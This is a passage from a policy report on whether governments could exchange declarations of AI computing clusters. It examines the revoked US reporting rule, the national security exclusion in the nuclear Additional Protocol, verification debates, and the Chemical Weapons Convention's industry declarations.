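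The most far-reaching objection came from the Center for Data Innovation. It argued that computing power is a poor guide to risk, since a model trained with less compute can be more dangerous than one trained with more, and that reporting should depend on how well a model performs. This is a reasonable criticism of a threshold for models, but it doesn't easily apply to clusters, because a cluster has no such performance to measure until someone has trained a model on it. If only performance triggered a report, the government would learn about a cluster after a model had been trained on it, or never. The Center did not propose a separate test for hardware, so it left the case for counting chips largely unanswered.

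The associations complained most about the workload. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, or about 333 hours each if there are 15. CCIA called this a vast underestimate, and SIIA and the Chamber reported similar views from their members. They are probably right, because a report would involve engineers, safety testers, sales staff and lawyers. But even ten times as many hours per company would be less than two full-time employees work in a year, which is a small burden for a company that can afford 100,000 H100s. SIIA's concern about start-ups is stronger, though few start-ups would have met the threshold.

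Confidentiality looks like the more serious concern. SIIA pointed to recent breaches of government-held information and warned that an intruder with access to one inbox could find both an encrypted report and its password. It suggested using a secure portal instead of email.

These comments don't show that the industry consented to the rule. The order had already settled that companies would report, and BIS was asking mainly about details, so an association that attacked the whole idea would have wasted its chance to improve the rule. Opponents could also wait for the election, which was less than a month away. MeriTalk later recalled that the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order because the party believed it stifled innovation.

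The comments are also weak evidence about any one hyperscaler. CCIA's members have long included Amazon, Google and Meta, but none of the three associations named the companies behind its position. SIIA spoke for nearly 400 companies, including academic publishers and financial information firms. The Chamber came closest to describing a cloud company when it listed teams "responsible for forecasting future customer compute needs" among the staff who would have to contribute. None of the comments discussed giving cluster data to a foreign government or an international body, so they show only how the industry bargains over domestic reporting.

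### What happened after January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a long list of Biden measures, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted the requirements on AI developers. Three days later Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed his advisers to identify anything done under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*.

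The reporting rule had never taken effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as proposed and not finalized, based on a copy from November 2024. Whether Commerce ever formally withdrew it is unconfirmed, but this makes little practical difference, because a proposed rule binds nobody and this one existed to carry out an order that Trump had revoked. Commerce did withdraw a separate, later rule on chip exports in March 2026, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. A former official thought that withdrawal reflected disagreement inside the administration about how to combine AI dominance with national security.

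So neither Biden's order nor the proposed rule now requires anyone to report a cluster. Newer federal measures and bills mostly deal with other things. Trump's order of June 2, 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to advanced models, and it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill that would go further. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in November 2026. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency their most powerful models, along with information about training, before release. That information might reveal which clusters a developer had used, but it would not reveal clusters that nobody had used for a model the bill covers.

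A bill from Senator Mark Warner comes closer to creating a register, though that is not its purpose. It would make data centers disclose their emissions and their energy and water use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Electricity use roughly indicates how much computing a site can do, so a government with those figures could identify the largest sites. It could not tell from them whether a site used AI chips or ordinary servers, or how fast the chips were.

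A later president could start again without waiting for Congress, as long as the Defense Production Act, which needs periodic renewal, remains available. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that Congress moved the Act's expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026. A House bill would extend it by another five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. On October 22, Trump invoked the Act to support oil production and refining, as Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported, so his administration evidently treats it as still in force. By the Act's own terms, the power to gather information lasts for two years after the Act expires.

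BIS still runs industrial surveys. In November 2026 it announced one with the Pentagon that will ask roughly 500 manufacturers about the obstacles to using additive manufacturing, such as 3D printing, in defense production. Newsroom America files the announcement under the Defense Production Act. Since the administration is willing to question hundreds of manufacturers, its refusal to continue a reporting scheme for at most 15 AI companies looks like a choice about AI policy rather than a general dislike of collecting data from business.

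Some supporters of the rule had seen this weakness. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) endorsed the rule and urged Congress to authorize it explicitly. If Congress had done so, Trump would have had to persuade it to repeal the statute or risk a lawsuit by ignoring it. Other governments would have little reason to rely on a US promise of regular declarations if a new president could stop the data on his first day in office.

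### From a report to Washington to a declaration abroad

Companies can accept reporting to their own government without accepting disclosure to others, and the Defense Production Act treats the two differently. When a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose its information unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who willfully discloses the information without that determination commits a crime and faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to report.

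The clause does not mention foreign governments. On an ordinary reading, giving a company's report to the Chinese government or an international body is a disclosure, so it would need a presidential finding. The Act sets no detailed test for such a finding. A president who wanted an exchange could argue that withholding American data harmed national defense because the United States would not get a Chinese list in return. Opponents would reply that Congress wrote the clause for domestic emergencies and never meant it to cover a standing arrangement with a rival. Nobody has tested either argument on cluster data. A compute statute modeled on the CLOUD Act would be safer than relying on a finding.

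The president might avoid the clause by declaring only totals. The number of clusters US companies operated and their combined capacity would not obviously disclose any one company's information. With 15 or fewer companies reporting, though, rivals could sometimes work out individual figures, especially if the declaration gave totals by region. Totals would also be much harder for another government to check.

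How much companies would lose depends on which details went abroad. For the largest sites, location is probably the least secret detail, though a complete official list would confirm which buildings hold the chips. The number and type of chips and the network that joins them are more sensitive, because they reveal what a company can train and how well it has solved the engineering problems of running many chips together. Biden's order required companies to report only a cluster's existence, location and total computing power, and a foreign government could not work out much about the chips or the network from that total. The register in the MIRI draft would cover the chips themselves and the links between them.

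Information about a company's plans is even more valuable. The proposed rule covered activity up to six months ahead, and a competitor who saw those notices would know roughly when a company could begin training its next large model. Suppliers of chips, land and electricity could use the same information to raise their prices. Agreements on declarations could list only clusters already in operation, which would remove much of the commercial danger but give other governments less warning.

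Hyperscalers also have to consider their customers' privacy. They rent many of their chips to AI developers and other companies, so a list of clusters can reveal how much computing power a particular customer has bought. Biden's order had already told Commerce to propose a separate rule requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. A customer in Europe or the Gulf might accept that Washington knows about its work, since it chose an American supplier, but it would have much more reason to object if the information went on to China. Cloud companies sell partly on the promise that they keep this information private, and the Trump administration now makes a similar promise when it offers American AI infrastructure to foreign governments.

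SIIA asked BIS to stay flexible enough to align its reports with requirements then being developed elsewhere, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the work of an international network of AI safety institutes, so that companies would not have to report similar information several times in different forms. The request is useful to anyone designing a declaration because common definitions would make it easier for governments to exchange reports later. However, SIIA's request was for governments to use matching forms, and they could do that without sharing the completed ones.

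The benefits of an exchange would also go mainly to governments. The US government would learn more about China's clusters but might not share this with Amazon or Microsoft, while the companies would bear the risk of a leak. Hyperscalers could still support a declaration if it replaced something they liked less, such as foreign inspectors or limits on training, or if their Chinese competitors had to reveal as much as they did. The chemical industry supported declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the need to protect commercial secrets doesn't rule out industry support.

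The proposed rule suggests that companies might seek a high threshold, infrequent reports, secure storage and no public access. A high threshold would suit a president too, because a short list of very large sites is easier to collect and check. Secure storage is harder to promise once the data leaves the country. If a later administration regretted the arrangement, it could immediately stop sending reports, but it could not recover those that other governments already had.

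## Nuclear inspections in the United States and the defense exclusion

The United States already gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an annual list of sensitive sites, many of them private. The IAEA, an affiliate of the United Nations, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The list covers civilian nuclear facilities and related research and manufacturing. The Additional Protocol, which the Senate approved as an Article II treaty, requires this declaration. Defense officials supported the treaty because a national security exclusion let them withhold whatever they needed to protect. They would probably want a similar clause in a compute declaration, but it would weaken that declaration more than it weakens the nuclear one.

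### From Iraq's hidden program to the first US declaration

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections, on all their peaceful nuclear material. The five recognized nuclear powers have no such duty. In 1967, President Johnson promised that the United States would accept the same safeguards on its civilian facilities, to show other countries that inspections would not put their companies at a commercial disadvantage. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), this offer was critical to persuading countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the treaty. The agreement took effect in 1980 and opened about 245 American facilities to inspection, though the IAEA had inspected fewer than 20 of them by 2004.

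After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had built a secret enrichment plant next to a declared site that the IAEA had safeguarded for years. Member states had asked the agency only to check that nobody diverted declared material, so it had little power to look for anything else.

The United States pushed for stronger rules, and a negotiating committee met 55 times in 1996 and 1997 to write a Model Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt it must declare much more, including their plans for the next ten years, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of key equipment and the buildings on each nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit undeclared places to resolve questions. While inspecting a declared site, they can demand to see its other buildings with as little as two hours' notice.

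Several close US allies hesitated to accept so much scrutiny. American negotiators helped to persuade them by promising that the United States would accept the whole text, with a national security exclusion added. The United States then took 11 years to produce its first declaration:

- June 1998: the United States signed its Additional Protocol.
- May 2002: President George W. Bush sent it to the Senate.
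- March 2004: the Senate consented.
- December 2006: Congress passed the implementing legislation.
- February 2008: Bush authorized agencies to collect the data.
- January 2009: the agreement entered into force.
- July 2009: the United States sent the IAEA its declaration.

Most of these dates come from *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The date of entry into force comes from *List of U.S. nuclear facilities declared to the IAEA under Additional Protocol* (2017), published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent nuclear experts.

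More than five years passed between the Senate's consent and the first US declaration, while Congress wrote the legislation and agencies prepared regulations and security reviews. Opposition in the Senate does not explain the delay. The committee approved the resolution of ratification by 19 votes to 0, and its Republican chairman, Richard Lugar, cited a Republican president's support on the Senate floor (Lugar 2004, *US Senate ratifies the Additional Protocol, March 31*). At that pace, a company could replace the chips in an AI cluster before the United States first declared them.

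The Additional Protocol went to the Senate as a treaty, even though the executive branch's analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, describes it as containing "no arms control or disarmament undertakings". This weakens the argument that a register of chips could avoid a two-thirds vote on the grounds that it limits nothing. Senators could cite the precedent, but it is not decisive, because the Protocol amended an earlier agreement that the Senate had also approved.

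The Protocol also lets the IAEA's board update the lists of activities and equipment that countries must report. Changes take effect after four months and do not need a new Senate vote. The United States sits on the board but has no veto. The committee accepted this arrangement on the understanding that changes would be technical or administrative. A compute agreement could let a similar board adjust the definition of a large cluster as chips improve, but senators might not consider a change technical if it lowered the threshold and brought in hundreds more companies.

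### How the exclusion works

The exclusion covers "activities with direct national security significance to the United States" and any locations or information associated with them. Officials can use it both when they draw up the declaration and when inspectors ask to visit:

1. Companies and agencies report their nuclear activities. The Commerce Department runs the national database, which also takes in reports from the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civilian nuclear regulator.
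2. Any department with a security interest in a site decides whether declaring it would expose protected work. If so, the department can leave out a piece of information, an activity or the whole location.
3. If the department believes it can protect its secrets during a visit, it can allow the declaration and rely on managed access. This means steps such as covering equipment, removing papers, logging off computers and, in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to certain areas.
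4. The president sends the draft to Congress 60 days before it goes to the IAEA.
5. If the IAEA later asks to visit a site, the department can limit what inspectors do there or invoke the exclusion again and refuse.

The affected department makes the security decision alone, following principles in a classified study that officials showed the committee. The IAEA cannot challenge the decision or ask for a reason. In a letter of April 2002, Kenneth Brill, the US ambassador to the agency, said that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of its rights and would declare only unclassified activities to which it could give inspectors enough access to verify its declarations. The IAEA did not reply, and the Senate made the letter's principles part of the terms of its consent.

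Congress made it easier to exclude a site from the declaration than to include one. GAO explains that the implementing act bars classified information from the declaration, along with any information of direct national security significance about sites associated with the Defense or Energy departments. Under the Senate's resolution, a president who wants to add a site must certify that adding it will not harm national security, and Congress then has 60 days to disapprove. To remove a site for security reasons, the president only has to notify Congress and explain why.

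The chemical weapons law also lets a president refuse an inspection, but the nuclear exclusion can keep a site off the list in the first place.

### The security reviews and the published list

The Defense Department planned to exclude all its own facilities from inspection and was more worried about the sites it did not own. More than 500 national laboratories, universities, fuel plants and factories might be open to inspection, and many of them did defense work. The department therefore wanted vulnerability assessments, which are studies of what an inspector could learn at a particular site. In an estimate printed by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Congressional Budget Office assumed 25 to 50 of these assessments a year at $80,000 to $400,000 each.

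The Energy Department expected each assessment to take about ten engineers five working days on site and to cost $220,000 on average. It needed around 50 assessments at its 35 eligible sites. The two departments had completed ten at Energy Department facilities in 1999 and 2000, but officials told the committee that these relied on outdated assumptions and would need to be revisited.

The Senate made the assessments a condition of its consent. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders Certifying Actions Related to the Protocol Additional*, President Bush certified that agencies would finish them and have rules for the exclusion in force within 180 days of ratification. When President Obama sent Congress the draft declaration in 2009, he certified that every department with a security interest in a listed site had examined that site.

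Before ratification, the State Department estimated that the Protocol could cover about 1,775 sites, including about 1,000 abandoned uranium mines. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the 266-page draft declaration of 2009 gave the addresses and specifications of hundreds of facilities.

The newspaper could describe the draft because the Government Printing Office had mistakenly posted it online. Officials had marked it with an IAEA confidentiality label that had no legal meaning in the United States, and House staff did not recognize the State Department's phrase "Sensitive but Unclassified". Senator Christopher Bond, the senior Republican on the intelligence committee, called the list "a virtual treasure map for terrorists", and an unnamed Pentagon official said the Defense Department was concerned.

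Officials from Commerce, Energy and the NRC later told GAO that the release did not appear to have damaged national security. Their agencies and the Defense Department had already screened the list, and most of the information was public elsewhere. They still considered the document sensitive because it put everything in one place. A list of American clusters would be sensitive for the same reason. The episode also shows that leaks can come from sources other than a foreign recipient. The committee had found that the IAEA consistently protected American information well.

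### Clusters that mix civil and classified work

A nuclear exclusion is fairly easy to apply because weapons work mostly happens at places the government owns or closely controls. Military and civilian AI computing are harder to separate because the same companies and government department can handle both. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion that covers work at every level of classification. The Energy Department's laboratories run some of the country's largest computers. Lawrence Livermore, in California, uses El Capitan to simulate nuclear weapons, while Argonne, near Chicago, mainly does open science and is the planned site of a 100,000-chip system involving Nvidia and Oracle.

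Cloud companies generally keep secret and top secret work on separate hardware with no connection to the internet. Sensitive but unclassified military work can share buildings, and sometimes machines, with civilian customers. The nuclear clause covers locations "associated with" national security activities. A department that applied the same wording to AI could withhold a whole commercial data center because of one customer.

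The table shows how much the wording matters, using invented numbers for a country with ten clusters of 100,000 chips each. Two clusters belong to the armed forces, three are commercial sites that use half their chips for classified work, and five are purely civilian.

| What the exclusion covers | Clusters declared | Chips declared |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Military-owned sites | 8 | 800,000 |
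| Military-owned sites and the chips doing classified work elsewhere | 8 | 650,000 |
| Every site associated with classified work | 5 | 500,000 |
| Only information about how chips are used | 10 | 1,000,000 |

The fourth version is closest to the nuclear wording, but it would hide half the country's capacity and give companies a reason to seek small defense contracts for sites they wanted to keep off the register. The third version's figure looks more precise but could be wrong by the time anyone read it, because an operator can move classified work between groups of chips overnight.

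The last version would give other governments the most information about capacity while keeping what the chips compute secret. The Energy Department has done something similar at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, where it has let the IAEA inspect surplus nuclear material while keeping other work secret. Clusters would be harder to divide this way because chips, unlike nuclear material in a vault, do not stay assigned to one purpose. The Pentagon might also object that the number of chips at a military site is itself a secret.

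### What China could do with the same clause

The exclusion did little harm to the purpose of the nuclear agreement. Everyone knew that the United States had nuclear weapons and would keep secret sites. Susan Burk, a senior State Department official, told the Senate that inspections in the United States would be "primarily" symbolic, showing that the country would accept the same burden as others. The inspectors' main work was in countries without nuclear weapons, which had no such exclusion. Congress recorded in *22 USC 8101* that American participation was "completely voluntary".

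A compute declaration between the United States and China would have no such division. Each government would want to know the other's total capacity, and China would expect the same exclusions as the United States. If the Chinese government alone decided what counted as national security, it could leave out military clusters, commercial clusters that served the security services, and perhaps any site where it had placed smuggled American chips. The United States could not demand an explanation, because it would have insisted on the same right.

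The exclusion would also make cheating harder to prove. Suppose American satellites found a large Chinese data center that was missing from the register. The omission would be a violation if there were no exclusion, but with one, Beijing could reply that the site was lawfully exempt, and the United States would be unable to show that China had broken the agreement.

Negotiators could limit the damage by requiring each side to declare the total number of chips it had excluded, or by capping that number. They could also require both sides to list every site above a very high threshold and let them keep secret only what each site is used for. Or they could allow no exclusions, as in the MIRI draft. Each option would give the armed forces less protection than they have under the Additional Protocol.

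### Where the defense agencies stand

Mark Esper, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, supported the Additional Protocol. He told the committee that it was potentially very intrusive, but that "liberal use" of the exclusion and managed access could contain the risk. He stressed that the United States could deny access "anytime, anyplace". Linton Brooks, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, also supported the treaty and warned that the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exemption". The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed ratification after finding that these protections met their concerns.

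The idea that the same agencies would oppose a compute declaration is an inference from their interests and this record. The record suggests that they would bargain over the exclusion before rejecting the whole agreement. But in 2004 they got almost everything they asked for, and a compute declaration that gave them as much might be worth little to either government.

The agencies' interests also differ. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, would want to protect its own clusters and its work on commercial ones. The Energy Department has long hosted inspectors and might find the procedures less alarming. Intelligence agencies would have secrets to protect, but they would also receive China's list of clusters to compare with what they already knew, and they would probably have to find what it left out.

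### The argument that China would cheat

The most complete security argument against AI agreements comes from outside the government. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that an agreement would bind only the United States. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank focused on nuclear strategy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They acknowledge that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the article's middle section, which contains much of their case against verification.

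Dodge and Hochberg first argue that American companies would more or less obey an AI treaty because American courts enforce the law against them. The Chinese Communist Party, they say, stands above the courts and would make sure that Chinese companies did not obey. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms control agreements. They add that China is behind in AI models and chips, so any rule that slowed both countries would help it catch up.

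They also think that inspectors could not catch cheating, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. In their view, computing time, trained models and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped, and a dishonest government would learn about its rival's systems from the rival's honest reports. Instead, they want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and expertise, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

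Much of this argument concerns limits on AI, and it is weaker against a declaration. A list of clusters would not slow American companies down, and the chips in a building can be counted even if it is difficult to see what a model is doing. But the concern about one-sided honesty still applies, because the United States could give an accurate list and receive a false one.

### What verification research says in reply

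*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined how well inspections and monitoring had caught violations of nuclear nonproliferation agreements, limits on American and Soviet or Russian nuclear weapons, and nuclear test bans. The strongest widely used system for each kind of agreement had no known major failure, and these systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems did fail, most notably by missing undeclared facilities, as in Iraq.

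This record shows that an agreement with a dishonest government can be verified. The systems Baker studied were designed for governments that might lie, and a false declaration could help to expose them. In 1992 IAEA samples showed that North Korea had left significant plutonium production out of its declaration, and later samples from Iran contradicted its denial that it had enriched uranium. Inspectors can also check countries' declarations against each other, since one country's exports should match another's imports. For chips, they could compare a Chinese register with foreign suppliers' sales records, though that would not reveal chips made in China.

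Baker's evidence is limited because the number of known attempts is small and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. Inspectors can collect particles left by nuclear work, but a chip leaves no comparable trace of what it has computed. Baker's optimism about AI depends on further research into ways of checking chips without exposing their data. He also thinks governments would accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while they treat AI security as a lower priority.

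His comparison is more encouraging on secrecy. Nearly all countries disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The armed forces of both countries therefore accepted declarations of some of their most sensitive sites in exchange for the same information. That makes it harder to argue that a data center's location must always stay secret.

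Verification's strong record comes from systems without the exclusion the Pentagon obtained in 2004. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA tries to confirm that countries without nuclear weapons have no secret facilities, and those countries cannot withhold sites on national security grounds. The later American and Soviet treaties covered the weapons themselves. A compute agreement that copied the American exclusion would therefore give up part of what made verification work, which would make Dodge and Hochberg's warning more plausible.

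Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Dodge and Hochberg note that other governments knew Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty but lacked the will to enforce it. With a declaration, the United States would at least have a simple response, which is to stop sending its own list.

Stronger export controls, the alternative that Dodge and Hochberg prefer, have a similar weakness. They argue that an AI agreement would be impossible to enforce, citing alleged chip smuggling through Singapore and attempts by Chinese organizations to access restricted chips through cloud services. But these are failures of export controls. If the United States can improve its chip tracking enough to make those controls work, it will also be better able to check a Chinese declaration.

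## Two weapons treaties that asked private industry for declarations

The nuclear industry had dealt with government inspectors for decades before the Additional Protocol. Two other agreements called for declarations from chemical and drug companies, which had much less experience of arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved by 74 votes to 26 on April 24, 1997, requires companies to declare certain chemicals they produce or use. The other agreement, a draft protocol, would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, before it could reach the Senate.

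Diplomats often used the chemical convention as their model for the biological protocol, so the two are similar enough to compare. They differed mainly in what companies stood to gain, how easily inspectors could check a declaration, and how hard the president pushed for each.

### What chemical companies declare

Many chemicals with ordinary uses are also precursors, meaning someone could use them to make a weapon. The convention sorts the most important ones into three lists, called schedules, and adds a broad category for other organic chemicals. Joseph Biden, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, explained the thresholds at a hearing nine days before the vote. The figures below come from the committee's record of that hearing, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

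| Category | Who must declare | Number in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: chemical weapons and direct precursors with little or no commercial use | Producers and users | 11 facilities |
| Schedule 2: direct precursors with limited commercial use | Producers and users, for most chemicals above one ton | Fewer than 35 facilities |
| Schedule 3: indirect precursors with wide commercial use | Facilities that produce, import or export more than 30 tons | About 100 facilities |
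| Other organic chemicals | Producers of more than 200 tons, or 30 tons if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Up to 1,800 companies |

About 90% of the roughly 2,000 companies covered only had to fill in a brief form. Oil refineries, explosives makers, plastics companies, breweries and factories that only bought Schedule 3 chemicals had nothing to declare. About 200 facilities had to report and were also subject to inspection, and the Commerce Department expected routine inspections of about 40 commercial sites a year.

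Jesse Helms, the committee's Republican chairman, gave much higher figures. He said the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000, many of which had never heard of it. Biden dismissed such claims as "old numbers and scare tactics".

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration told Congress that it had tested its draft forms and refined them after comments from industry, and that the forms covered only what the convention required. The same bureau, by then renamed BIS, proposed the rule on AI clusters in 2024.

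### Why the industry wanted the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group of nearly 200 companies, campaigned for ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its board sent Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, a letter signed by executives from Dow, DuPont, Exxon's chemical arm and Monsanto, among others. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) quotes an industry representative who said that senators acted surprised whenever he tried to persuade them to support the treaty. Chemical companies had, after all, opposed the 1925 Geneva Protocol against the use of poison gas.

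Trade was the most concrete reason. The convention requires its members to restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. American chemical companies exported more than $60 billion worth of goods a year. The restrictions threatened only part of that, but William Reinsch of the Commerce Department warned that allies would have to impose them on American firms. According to Biden, the United States had insisted on these penalties under Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush to punish countries that refused to ratify. By 1997, the penalties gave American companies a reason to lobby the Senate to approve the convention.

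The companies had also protected their secrets. Frederick Webber, the association's president, testified that protecting confidential business information had been its top priority and that it had succeeded. Under the convention, the government and the inspectors' organization can negotiate a "facility agreement" that settles in advance which areas, computers and records inspectors may see at a site. The company can help prepare it.

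Webber credited this success to the industry's part in the drafting. His association had worked with Republican and Democratic administrations for about 20 years, helped to write the rules for inspections and record-keeping, and tested them repeatedly. The industry also had little to lose, because Congress had voted in 1985 to stop making chemical weapons and American companies already worked under strict export controls. The treaty would hold foreign competitors to similar rules.

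Some companies disagreed. Helms noted that the association represented only 191 firms, and he quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, who argued that big companies cope with regulation better than small ones and can benefit when it keeps competitors out. Webber replied that a third of his members had annual sales below $100 million. Opponents also submitted a letter from the chief executive of Sterling Chemicals, though another Sterling executive had signed the board's letter supporting the treaty. The high thresholds weaken the small-business objection, but, as Rumsfeld's argument implies, an association led by large firms may still accept costs that smaller ones would find hard to bear.

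### How the treaty got past Helms and Lott

The convention came from Republican administrations. Reagan proposed it in 1984, and the Bush administration finished negotiating and signed it in January 1993. President Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. MIT Technology Review attributes the delay that followed to a ten-month dispute over the military use of tear gas, and then to White House passivity in 1994, when Democrats still controlled the Senate. Republicans won both houses of Congress that autumn, and in September 1996 the treaty came close to defeat.

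Parachini (1997), in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*, explains what changed over the next seven months. Parachini had coordinated groups that campaigned for the treaty, but writes candidly about the administration's mistakes. One change was that the presidential election had passed. Several Republicans who voted yes in 1997 would have found it hard to give Clinton a victory while their own candidate was losing to him. The other was a deadline. The sixty-fifth country ratified in October 1996, so the treaty would enter into force 180 days later with or without the United States, and the trade penalties could then apply.

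Helms still controlled the committee. He and the chairmen of the Intelligence and Armed Services committees opposed the treaty, and he held it back for months. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright courted him and gave a lecture named after him at a university in his home state. He gave way after Clinton agreed to merge three foreign policy agencies into the State Department, a reorganization unrelated to chemical weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Key Players and Profiles* says Helms used the treaty as a bargaining chip.

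Lott did not announce his position until the last day of debate, which protected him from the right wing of his party and kept many of his followers undecided. Parachini thinks the delay forced Clinton to make more concessions. Lott was the only member of the Republican leadership to vote yes.

The White House meanwhile worked to show that the treaty would not weaken the country's defense. Seventeen retired senior commanders signed a letter of support, and Clinton's Republican defense secretary, William Cohen, promoted the treaty on television. Helms answered with four former defense secretaries who urged the Senate to reject it.

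ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51* shows that all 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted yes. The treaty would have failed if eight of those 29 Republicans had voted no.

### What the Senate demanded in return

Negotiators drafted 33 conditions and agreed on 28, according to the Congressional Record. The Senate adopted the 28 together, and Clinton (1997) promised to carry them out in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Several would matter in drafting a compute agreement that included inspections.

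The last condition in the resolution the U.S. Senate (1997) passed deals with search warrants. If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government must first get an administrative warrant by showing that it chose the site by the agreed rules. A challenge inspection, in which one country accuses another of cheating, needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause, and Helms had complained at the hearing that the administration refused to require one. Moore (1997), in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Heritage Foundation paper against the treaty, describes the final wording as a compromise that Lott and Helms won.

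The criminal standard could block an inspection that the convention requires. An accusing government may rely on spies or satellites and be unwilling to show its evidence to an American judge. If the judge then found no probable cause, the inspection could not go ahead without the owner's consent.

Another condition forbids sending any sample collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory. Inspectors therefore have to rely on analysis done in the country, and other governments could demand the same rule.

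The Senate also set a penalty for leaks. If an employee of the inspectors' organization reveals an American company's secrets and causes it a loss, the United States withholds half its annual contribution to the organization's regular budget unless the employee's immunity from lawsuits ends within a set time or the company gets another satisfactory remedy.

Congress wrote the domestic law only in October 1998, almost 18 months after the treaty took effect. The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) lets an owner refuse entry "for any reason or no reason", but a judge must promptly issue the warrant for a routine inspection if the government's paperwork is in order. A refusal therefore usually buys time and not much else. The act also:

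- keeps inspectors away from financial, pricing, personnel and research data unless the convention requires access;
- sends an FBI agent with every inspection team;
- bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from going along, presumably because companies feared that a weapons inspection would turn into an ordinary regulatory one;
- lets a company sue the US government over stolen secrets and, once it has made a basic case, puts the burden of disproving the claim on the government.

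The most far-reaching provision is section 307, which is still in the U.S. Code and allows the president to refuse any inspection that he determines "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The convention allows managed access during a challenge inspection, as the nuclear protocol does, but gives a country no general right to turn inspectors away. A president who used section 307 would therefore probably put the United States in breach of the treaty while obeying American law. The section applies to any facility in the country, so the president could also refuse an inspection of a private company's site if he decided that the site mattered to national security.

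### The draft protocol on biological weapons

Countries began negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. According to Brugger's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*, the chairman, Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text in March 2001, and the new George W. Bush administration spent months reviewing it.

The 218-page draft would have required governments to declare their biodefense programs, as well as work on listed microbes and toxins and some other biological facilities. A new international organization would have visited some of the declared sites and could also have investigated suspected violations. Supporters thought a government tempted to cheat would be less confident of hiding it if declarations, visits and investigations could each expose an inconsistency. They did not expect these measures to uncover every secret laboratory.

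On July 25, 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley told the negotiators in Geneva that the United States could not accept the draft and that no changes would make it acceptable. *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) called this a double rejection, because Washington refused both the text and any further effort to negotiate such an agreement. About fifty countries had already spoken, and the Acronym Institute reports that some diplomats suspected some of these countries had rushed to endorse the draft for easy political credit, knowing that the Americans were about to reject it. The talks then collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

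### The reasons Washington gave

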